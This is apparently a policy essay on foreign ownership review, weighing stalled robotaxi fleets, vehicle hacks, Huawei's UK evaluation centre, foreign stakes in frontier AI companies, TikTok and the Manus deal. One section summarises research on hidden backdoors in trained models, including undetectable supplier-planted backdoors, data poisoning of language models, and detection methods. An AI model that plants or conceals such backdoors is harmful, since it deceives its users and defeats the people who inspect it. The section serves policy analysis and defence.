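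### How many stalled cars freeze a city

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone disabled many connected cars at once. They simulated a three-lane road where drivers keep their distance and change lanes when that helps, then stopped randomly chosen cars and checked whether the others could get past.

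Once enough cars had stopped, they often happened to line up across every lane and block traffic completely. In dense traffic each car takes up about seven meters, so no car can pass between two stopped cars in neighboring lanes if they are less than 14 meters apart. The team turned this into a formula, which also worked on recorded positions of real American drivers.

On a one-kilometer road with two lanes, a stopped car in one lane and a stopped car in the other will be close enough together to block the road about 2.8 percent of the time. If *n* cars stop in each lane, there are *n* × *n* pairs with one car in each lane, and the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is 1 − 0.972^(*n* × *n*). With six stopped cars per lane, there are 36 pairs and a 64 percent chance of a blockage.

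If one operator's cars all stop, the number of stopped cars is the operator's share of the traffic multiplied by the number of cars on the road. The table shows the chance that this blocks the road.

| Operator's share of cars | Moderate traffic (40 cars per km in each lane) | Heavy traffic (100 cars per km in each lane) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2 percent | 11 percent |
| 5 percent | 11 percent | 51 percent |
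| 10 percent | 36 percent | 94 percent |
| 20 percent | 84 percent | Almost certain |

Doubling an operator's share quadruples the number of pairs, so the danger rises much faster than the size of the fleet.

The team then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. The street network broke into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometer of lane. That is about 10 percent of the cars the streets can hold, or 30 percent of those on the road in medium traffic. Stopping 2,500 cars left more than 95 percent of the streets open, but in one run it blocked over 70 percent of the roads in the neighborhood just south of Central Park.

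Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for around 10 percent of vehicles registered in New York State. If every car of one of these brands stopped at rush hour, the chance of city-wide disruption in the model is above 40 percent, and if two brands stopped, it is above 95 percent. Two of the companies are Japanese and two are American. A US ban on Chinese-controlled carmakers, which sell hardly any cars in the US, does not reduce this risk today, though it may stop another large brand from adding to it.

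The model exaggerates the effect by assuming that all the cars stop at the same instant and that nobody tows them away. The brand estimate also assumes an attacker could stop every registered car, although many older cars have no modem. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the ordinary jams that build up behind a few stalled cars, so serious disruption would start well below the threshold. No attack on this scale has happened, so nobody can check the forecast against a real one.

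Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks that each serve 5 percent of the cars, an attack on one would have less than a 10 percent chance of splitting the city into disconnected parts.

### Stoppages without an attacker

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. At about 5 p.m. there were more requests than the staff could handle quickly, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

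Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area that day and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA also reported that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

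These 829 cars were far fewer than the 2,500 that left most of Manhattan's streets open in the model, and most were not permanently stuck. A fleet can therefore endanger people with far fewer stuck cars than it would take to stop traffic across a city, because an ambulance needs a specific street to be clear when it arrives.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *San Francisco power outage exposes limits of self-driving*. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the company's response, including a fleet-wide update that gives the cars more information about power cuts.

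Other causes have stopped Waymo's cars since then. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November the company paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

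Baidu had a similar failure in China. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of its robotaxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). A few weeks later Beijing suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide (Gioino 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

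An American company caused the stoppages in San Francisco and a Chinese one caused the stoppage in Wuhan, so a foreign ownership review would have had no reason to examine either fleet. Waymo was also not fully open with officials, despite being domestically owned. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote worker handled.

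These accidents show what a stoppage does but give little evidence of how likely a deliberate one is. Waymo had good reason to get its cars moving again, whereas a hostile owner could pick the worst day, leave the cars where they were and withhold the staff who know how to move them.

### Hidden flaws in trained models

A trained model can contain a backdoor, a flaw that has no effect until the model receives an input carrying a secret signal. A driving model with a backdoor could read stop signs correctly throughout its tests but misread one that carried the signal.

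Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a supplier can plant backdoors that buyers cannot feasibly detect. Their proofs cover classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and rest on standard assumptions in cryptography about which problems computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. The guarantee depends on how much the buyer can see:

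- If the buyer can only run the model, the supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier, and the buyer will not find a single input that exposes it.
- If the buyer can also see every parameter and all the training data, the supplier can still hide one in certain simple networks. The supplier trains the network in the agreed way and tampers only with the random numbers that the training uses.

Those simple networks have a single hidden layer, while a modern driving system has many. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the result to deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on how far the later layers can stretch or squeeze their inputs. The supplier of such a network can make two very different inputs look almost identical to the model, but this is less power than choosing any output. They also point out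 that the backdoor in one of the 2022 constructions gives the supplier no advantage, because an outsider without the secret can do at least as well. Nobody has shown that the theorems apply to the software of any vehicle on the road.

Outsiders can plant backdoors too, by slipping bad examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 documents were not enough. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and in related experiments further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor. Driving models learn mostly from a company's own recordings,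 which are harder for strangers to edit than web pages, but the contractors who label the recordings can edit them.

The company that trains a model can hide a backdoor better than outsiders can. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters only through the labels on poisoned data, a defender with full access to the model can work out what triggers it. The defender needs as many examples of the trigger as the attacker used, which may be hard to obtain. The result does not cover the 2022 backdoors, because the trainer plants them through the random numbers or directly in the parameters.

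Only a model's trainer can use the methods that are hardest to detect, which is a good technical reason to ask who supplies the model. But the trainer may not be the owner, since an American company may license a model that a Chinese supplier trained.

Methods for detecting poisoned AI models are improving but offer no guarantee. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned language models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It works best when the trigger and the resulting output are fixed. Another method, from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), identified the general subject of a model's trigger but not the trigger itself. Knowing the subject could help an inspector decide what to examine next.

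Robots are harder to inspect than chatbots. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-controlled machines, notes that researchers now study attacks triggered by physical objects and attacks with effects as subtle as a slow drift in a robot's movements. Some models turn camera images directly into movements and produce no written plan that a person could check. The survey recommends tracing where training data came from, confirming that nobody has altered the model's parameters, and comparing versions of a model. These checks would help as much with a domestic supplier as with a foreign one.

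### Break-ins at familiar brands

Outsiders have hacked into vehicles without help from the owner or the maker. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection and cut its power while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

In 2010 a dismissed employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars or set off their horns. He did this through a system the dealership used to immobilize the cars of customers who fell behind on payments. In late 2024 researchers found a weakness in an internal website at Subaru, the Japanese carmaker, that let them locate, unlock and start customers' cars. Subaru fixed it within a day.

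All of these people used ordinary weaknesses, such as a poorly protected website and a password that still worked. Critics of nationality tests conclude that a government worried about remote access should check every brand for such weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service can exploit them too, so excluding a Chinese carmaker does not stop Chinese hackers from getting into American cars.

### What an owner can do that a hacker cannot

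A hacker has to find a weakness in a car's software, which the maker can repair, whereas the maker can change the software through the updates its cars are built to accept.

In October 2025, up to 24,238 plug-in hybrid Jeep Wranglers may have received a faulty over-the-air update that could make them lose power while moving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator. The regulator had received over 200 complaints by October 14, and the company changed a setting on its servers to stop the failures. It knew of no crashes or injuries. If a company can cut the power in thousands of cars by mistake, it could also do so on purpose.

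A brand's nationality is a poor guide to who owns it. Jeep is an American brand, but its parent, Stellantis, has its headquarters in the Netherlands. Defenders of ownership tests reply that they are concerned about particular governments, not foreigners in general.

The Commerce Department justifies its connected-vehicle rule by pointing to Chinese law that can compel companies to help the state. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. That wording gives Beijing a clearer basis for demanding a fleet's recordings than for ordering the fleet to stop. But Beijing may not need a law to do either, because it controls companies' licences and can detain their managers.

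Democratic governments also try to compel companies to write software. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write a special version of its phone software so that the FBI could get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. A Chinese carmaker given such an order would have little chance of fighting it in open court. The owner's home country therefore does affect the risk, because governments differ in what they can demand in secret and whether anyone can refuse.

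Timing strengthens the defenders' argument, because an owner may turn hostile years after an inspection and send a harmful update then.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation center

Britain tried inspection with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whose equipment was widely used in British phone networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which Huawei paid for, opened in 2010. Its staff examined the company's products under the supervision of British security officials. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre's work to the government's National Security Adviser.

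The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the center learned more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, judged that the center had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, covering 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance" of this. One difficulty in those years was that the center could not reliably confirm that the source code it read was the code running in Britain's networks.

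In 2019 the board reported further serious problems in how Huawei developed its software. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. The flaws came from poor engineering, but such flaws are still dangerous because anyone who finds them, including the Chinese state, can use them.

The 2020 report found that the center's own abilities had improved. An Ernst & Young audit raised no major concern about the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters (Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*). But Huawei had made limited progress on repairs, so the level of assurance stayed the same (Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices*).

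Both sides can use this record. Inspection found real defects that a test based on ownership would have missed. But nearly a decade of privileged access did not make officials confident in the equipment, and the board's work could not show how Huawei would behave in a crisis. Britain also had no comparable center for Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's European rivals, so these reports cannot show whether Huawei's engineering was unusually bad.

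In July 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US sanctions had restricted Huawei's access to chips, and British officials doubted they could vouch for the replacement chips. The decision therefore had more to do with a supply problem than with anything inspectors had found in the equipment.

Parliament then passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which combines the two approaches. It imposes security duties on all telecoms providers and lets ministers restrict particular high-risk suppliers.

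A center like this would have a harder job with robotaxis, because their software changes often and consists partly of learned parameters. The center could still confirm that the cars run the version it tested.

### The protectionism charge

Critics also say that security rules shield domestic manufacturers from cheaper Chinese ones, and some officials' remarks lend support to this view. In February 2024, when President Joe Biden ordered the inquiry that led to the connected-vehicle rule, he said that China was "determined to dominate the future of the auto market". Gina Raimondo, his commerce secretary, later insisted that the rule was about national security and not trade. Senator Bernie Moreno's warning against ceding the industry to China, like Biden's remark, is about competition.

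Trade figures only partly support the charge of protectionism. Chinese brands sold almost no cars in the United States, and in September 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese-built electric cars to 100 percent. The connected-vehicle rule therefore did little to protect American carmakers from imports that were already uneconomic. But it does protect them from Chinese companies that might build cars in the United States and so avoid the tariff on finished cars. The rule shut out Polestar even though it made cars in South Carolina.

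A government can protect its industry without claiming a security threat. The European Union, which had a much larger import problem, did so with electric cars. Chinese-built cars rose from about 4 percent of its electric car sales in 2020 to about a quarter in 2023. In October 2024 it imposed extra tariffs on them, openly justifying the tariffs as a response to Chinese subsidies.

A rule's design is better evidence of its purpose than speeches by the officials who wrote it. The connected-vehicle rule burdens Ford, which needs permission to import an American-designed car from its Chinese factory, and it lets Waymo use Chinese-built vans. A purely protectionist rule would be unlikely to do either. The drone listing looks much more protectionist, even if it is also meant to secure wartime supply, because it covers drones from friendly countries and rewards foreign makers for moving production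 to the United States. China's long delay in approving Tesla's driving software also raises the suspicion of protectionism.

The security risk can be real even when a government has protectionist motives. But such a government is likely to exaggerate the risk and to ban foreign-owned companies rather than impose conditions on them, which is a reason to demand published evidence.

### Which harms ownership review reaches

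Ownership is a good measure for some of the five feared harms and a poor one for others.

| Harm | What a review of owners or suppliers can reach | What needs a standard for every maker |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | An investor's access to code, designs and staff | Protection against theft by outsiders |
| Data collection | An owner or its government opening the recordings | Limits on what machines record, who can open it and how long anyone keeps it |
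| Remote disabling or misuse | A deliberate order from the owner | Staged updates, a second signature, and plans for moving stalled machines |
| Hidden flaws | A hostile supplier that trains the model | Checks on training data, contractors and the software actually running |
| Dependence on a supplier | A foreign takeover of an important supplier | Backup suppliers and the right to keep machines running |

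Ownership review is best suited to preventing technology transfer, because the investment itself can give the investor access to the technology. TuSimple is the clearest example. A security standard would not have helped much in that case, since the staff who sent data to Foton were authorized to use the company's systems.

An ownership review can keep out a hostile owner, the one party that could disable cars remotely without breaking into the system. It does nothing about hackers, faulty updates or a shortage of remote staff, and the last two have already stopped cars. Standards for every maker would reduce the damage from all of these causes. For example, if a company could update only a small part of its fleet at a time, a bad update would stop fewer cars, whether it was accidental or deliberate. The operator or an independent body would have to enforce that limit, because a hostile owner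 could ignore its own rule.

In the traffic model, a company whose cars make up 10 percent of heavy traffic can block a main road almost every time they stop together, while one with 2 percent usually cannot. Regulators could therefore set how strict their requirements are by the number of machines that a single signing key can reach in one city, and consider the owner's home government separately. Waymo would then face strict requirements in San Francisco sooner than a Chinese company with a dozen test cars in London.

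## Foreign investors in frontier AI companies

Ownership review is most effective at preventing technology transfer, and a frontier AI company's assets are mostly technology. These companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their main asset is the models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

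Building these models costs far more than building self-driving trucks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That is about 175 times what TuSimple had raised when it applied to list its shares. Few investors can supply that much, and several that can are state funds in the Gulf and Singapore.

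### The known stakes

| Company | State-linked foreign investors | Other foreign investors | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | SoftBank (Japan), with about 11 percent at the end of 2025 | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | GIC and Temasek (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Samsung and SK hynix (South Korea) | A trust elects the majority |
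| xAI, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Oman Investment Authority, Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) | Elon Musk, through his majority of SpaceX's votes |

MGX has invested in all three companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round together with the US investor Coatue (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). GIC also helped lead the $65 billion round that followed, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*.

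AI companies usually announce who joined a funding round but not how large a stake each investor received or what rights came with the shares. CFIUS has not published a decision on any of these stakes. The closest known case involved Rain AI, a Californian chip startup that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made a fund owned by the Saudi state oil company sell its shares in Rain.

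AI companies also do some of their own screening. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX had to sell its roughly 8 percent stake in Anthropic in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The sale raised $884 million (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*). An arm of Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest part, about $500 million of non-voting shares.

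Anthropic changed course on Gulf money in July 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo that Wired published that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wanted the stakes to be purely financial, but he worried that the hope of further investment could give these governments "soft power" over the company even without formal rights. An ownership review looks for rights such as board seats and vetoes, so it would have trouble finding this kind of influence.

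### Two percent, with and without a seat

Suppose a foreign state fund buys 2 percent of a listed AI company worth $1 trillion. It pays $20 billion for ordinary shares on the stock exchange and gets nothing else. In a second case, the company also lets the fund send a non-voting observer to board meetings and gives it quarterly briefings on how the company trains its models.

| Test | Passive 2 percent | 2 percent with observer and briefings |
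|---|---|---|
| Does the fund control the company? | No | No |
| Does it get technical information that is not public? | No | Yes, through the briefings |
| Does it have a board seat or observer? | No | Yes |
| Does it have a say in decisions about the technology, beyond its votes? | No | Not from these rights alone |
| Can CFIUS review the stake? | No | Yes, if the company counts as a sensitive business |

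The amount invested does not affect the result. CFIUS could review a $1 million stake that came with an observer seat, even though it could not review the $20 billion stake without one. The fund could not avoid review by buying the shares first and asking for the seat later, because the regulations treat a change in an investor's rights as a transaction that CFIUS can examine.

An AI company is not automatically a sensitive business, but it can qualify by dealing in critical technologies, which US law defines mainly by reference to export-control lists. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to its list, but that May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A company can also qualify by holding certain personal data, such as health or location records, on more than a million people. A company with a popular chatbot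 may well hold such data, since many users describe their illnesses to the chatbot.

In the second version, the fund would probably not have to file, because its 2 percent stake is far below the 25 percent of votes at which government-backed investors must file. A separate filing requirement applies if the company's critical technology would need an export license to go to the fund's country, which depends on what the export-control lists cover.

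If CFIUS did review the stake, it could attach modest conditions that require the observer to leave the room when directors discuss training methods and limit the briefings to finance. The fund would keep its return without learning the company's secrets.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 with a structure that separates money from power more sharply than TuSimple's did. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed for the listing, describes five classes of shares:

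- Class A, which the public buys, carries one vote per share.
- Class N has the same economic rights but no votes, and belongs mainly to strategic business partners.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company of the seven founders and carries 50.1 percent of the general votes.
- Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board.
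- Class E gives employees a vote on a few matters.

The Class A shares together therefore carry 49.9 percent of the general votes. A foreign fund that bought 2 percent of them would have about 1 percent of the general votes (0.02 × 49.9). It would lose any vote on which the founders disagreed with it, even if every other public shareholder took its side. The fund's votes could not affect the trust's directors.

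Classes F, T and E carry no economic rights, so the founders' deciding vote comes from a share that pays no dividends. The strategic partners may have billions of dollars at stake but no vote. A threshold based on the percentage of shares, like the 15 percent in the bill on Chinese cars, would therefore not measure control of the company. To determine who controls Anthropic, officials would need to look at the membership of the founders' company and the trust. A foreign person could gain power by joining either body without buying any listed shares.

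Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. So a review that cleared an investor in 2026 could be out of date after a few departures.

Anthropic's structure makes it hard for a shareholder to take over the company but does little to limit what a shareholder can learn. The founders could invite an investor to technical briefings, and their 50.1 percent majority would make that easier. TuSimple's founders used a similar majority to remove the directors who enforced the government's conditions.

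### TikTok and the limits of supervision

In all these cases a foreign investor holds a small part of an American company. TikTok posed the reverse problem because its Chinese owner's algorithm runs in the United States. The US government spent more than six years looking for a way to supervise the algorithm or separate it from its owner.

TikTok's algorithm chooses each user's next video based on what they watched before. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, entered the US market on a large scale in 2017 by buying the video app Musical.ly, without filing with CFIUS. The committee opened a review in 2019. President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell in 2020, and when the order did not take effect, the company and the committee negotiated.

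In August 2022 TikTok submitted a draft national security agreement of about 90 pages. Under the draft, a new US subsidiary with government-approved directors would handle Americans' data. The US software company Oracle would store the data, inspect TikTok's source code and build the app from the code it had checked. The government could order TikTok to shut down in the United States if it broke the terms. TikTok says it spent more than $2 billion carrying out parts of the plan.

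Officials rejected the draft and later explained why in court filings. Some American data would still have gone to China, and ByteDance's managers there would have kept influence over the US business. The officials also doubted that anyone could check compliance. TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years, during which ByteDance's engineers would keep changing the code. The government did not trust ByteDance to comply without effective checks.

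The government had some reason to distrust ByteDance. In December 2022 the company admitted that employees had looked up American journalists' data while trying to trace leaks. But the government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. TikTok complained that officials stopped negotiating in earnest after receiving the draft and never told the company what was wrong with it. Polestar later made the same complaint about the Commerce Department.

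In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies could no longer serve the app. The act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if, among other things, people or companies based in an adversary country own at least 20 percent of it. It also bars the new owners from working with ByteDance to run the recommendation algorithm.

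On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act. The court relied on the danger that China could obtain data about TikTok's 170 million American users. It did not decide whether the fear of manipulated videos alone would have justified the law. President Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his administration arranged a sale.

The TikTok sale closed in January 2026 and created a joint venture for the US app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 percent. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, a tenth of a percentage point below the legal limit. The venture controls American users' data and content moderation. It retrains the algorithm on that data and keeps the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance still runs advertising and online shopping.

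Control of the algorithm remains the weak point of the TikTok deal. Chinese officials described the plan as a license to use ByteDance's algorithm, not a sale. Beijing had a say in the deal because China had put personalized recommendation technology on its export-control list in 2020. Critics ask how a licensed algorithm fits with a U.S. law that forbids cooperation on running it. That depends on whether ByteDance's engineers still supply changes to the algorithm, and the companies have not published the license.

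### What carries over to AI models

The safeguards that Oracle's hosting provides for TikTok also work well for AI models. A domestic company can run a foreign-built model on its own servers, which keeps users' conversations from the developer and stops the developer from changing the model remotely.

Inspection works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. Oracle would have needed years to read TikTok's code, but people wrote that code, so a reader can in principle understand it. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, and tests of the model's behavior can miss a backdoor.

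A recommendation algorithm learns mostly from what users watch, so retraining it on new American data can replace much of what it learned. Retraining a general model from scratch costs about as much as building one. Training the existing weights further is much cheaper, but a backdoor can survive it.

Foreign ownership reviews can also be too slow for AI companies, which replace their leading models within months. The TikTok case took over six years from the opening of the review to the sale.

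### Manus, bought and returned

In 2026 China used ownership review against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, which had bought Manus for about $2 billion in late December 2025. Manus makes an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as market research and coding by itself. Its developers started in Wuhan and Beijing, then moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025 and closed the Chinese operations.

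China's commerce ministry announced on January 8 that it would look into Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). From March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China (The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*). On April 27 China's foreign investment review office, its counterpart to CFIUS, ordered the companies to undo the purchase.

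*China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) describes China's order to unwind the deal as a one-line statement. The order gave no reasons, and *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (Trivium China, 2026) points out that it did not explain why Beijing had authority over a company based in Singapore. American buyers have little ground to object in principle, since CFIUS can also review a deal after it closes, but a US court did at least rule that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it.

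O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls the acquisition the first completed deal that China has unwound under its 2021 review measures. The law firm notes that the order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which suggests that officials focused on the company's Chinese origins rather than its registered address. Officials had other tools, but export controls and data rules could not have reversed a change of ownership, and a competition case would have required evidence and published reasons.

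Manus announced on August 11 that it was becoming independent again and warned that some users might lose data they had created with its agents (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)). Three earlier investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, are buying Meta's shares in Manus for roughly what Meta paid, and Tencent will become the largest shareholder, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). That price may be low, because Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by June, up from $100 million when Meta bought it, though Meta's advertising system had helped it grow.

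The order returned the shares but could not undo what Meta had learned. Meta had reportedly already integrated Manus's staff and technology into its own. The order came four months after the purchase, and the split came more than three months after that, which was ample time to study an agent's design. The order was probably more effective as a warning to other founders, because it showed that moving to Singapore would not put their companies beyond Beijing's reach. The travel ban gave officials leverage over Manus's founders that corporate restructuring could not remove.

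### Export controls and outbound investment

China is now trying to act before AI technology leaves the country. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

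A rule like this might have covered Manus's transfer of its technology to Singapore in mid-2025, when there was no foreign buyer to review. It would do less about founders who leave with their knowledge and write new code abroad.

The United States also has outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, that require Americans to report some investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and prohibit others. The Treasury received about 100 reports in the first 21 months (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026)).

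On October 22 the Treasury proposed much tighter rules. The current rules distinguish advanced AI from ordinary AI partly by the amount of computing used in training. The proposal drops those thresholds and prohibits investment in Chinese AI systems in general, which would include agent software, autonomous vehicles and drones, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Comments are due by December 7, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

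The proposal also broadens who counts as Chinese. It would cover a company anywhere if a Chinese person can direct its management, and it would treat a company as based where it does most of its business. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to prevent another case like Manus. The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by the American firm Benchmark Capital after Manus moved to Singapore. Washington and Beijing have thus both concluded that an AI company's registered address is a poor guide to its nationality.

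### What ownership review misses

A foreign state can steal a company's AI models without owning shares in it. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that the Chinese government could steal the most advanced American models and quickly adapt them. The policy group IFP (2025) argues that the AI industry underinvests in defending itself against foreign states and calls this a market failure. This is plausible, because the company pays for the security while the whole country would bear much of the loss from a theft.

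Employees can also take technology out of a company. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Google is an American company, and no investor took part in the theft.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using them, including its own non-American employees, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone within hours, presumably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that they stayed offline worldwide for 18 days.

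The order applied to people whom an ownership review cannot cover, but it had very serious drawbacks. It treated a researcher in Anthropic's own offices the same as a foreign intelligence officer, and it cut off American customers to whom it did not apply.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, one of two federal blacklistings of the company that Fortune (2026) counted by mid-June. AllMind reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Officials can misuse a broad power over technology suppliers even when foreign ownership is not at issue, which is another argument for requiring them to publish their reasons.

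*Licenses and sales* transfer technology by contract. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms sell AI training data to Chinese labs, which use it to build their models. The buyers acquire no part of the sellers, so CFIUS has nothing to review. Dagher argues that the government could stop these sales under existing law.

Cloud access lets a foreign company train or run models on restricted chips that never leave the United States. A bill before Congress would give export-control officials more power over this access, according to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. CFIUS can review a foreign investor who buys into the data center, but ordinarily not a foreign customer who rents computing power there.

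AI companies also depend on foreign-owned data centers. OpenAI is a partner in a large data center project in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building. A government that controls a data center's building and electricity has leverage over any company that runs models there, and a review of OpenAI's shareholders would not reveal that leverage.

### Proposals to widen the review

*AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025) points out that government lawyers already have broad powers over investment and exports. But the White House wants to extend CFIUS, and its summer 2026 National Security Science and Technology Strategy contains three plans to do so, according to Covington.

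The first is to monitor certain "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds a new business instead of buying one. If a Chinese AI company opened a laboratory in California and hired researchers from its American rivals, CFIUS could not intervene today, because the company would not have bought a US business. Monitoring would close this gap, but the risk lies in what the researchers already know, so officials might do better to enforce trade-secret and export law against the people who pass it on.

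The strategy also calls for wider jurisdiction over critical technologies. This could settle whether a frontier AI company counts as a sensitive business, and so whether CFIUS can review the 2 percent stake with an observer. If the wider jurisdiction covered AI in general, it would also include thousands of small companies that only use a model, and CFIUS is short of experienced staff.

The third aim is to find more deals that nobody filed with CFIUS. In 2025 CFIUS looked into 90 such potential transactions, made official inquiries about 62 and requested filings for nine. This is the cheapest of the three aims and perhaps the most useful, since the reviews of TuSimple and TikTok began about two years or more after the investments.

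The strategy would also have CFIUS weigh American technological leadership in its reviews. This factor suits AI companies, whose value to the country lies largely in being ahead. It would also move the committee further from security toward industrial policy, since a foreign investor could fail on this factor without posing any threat.
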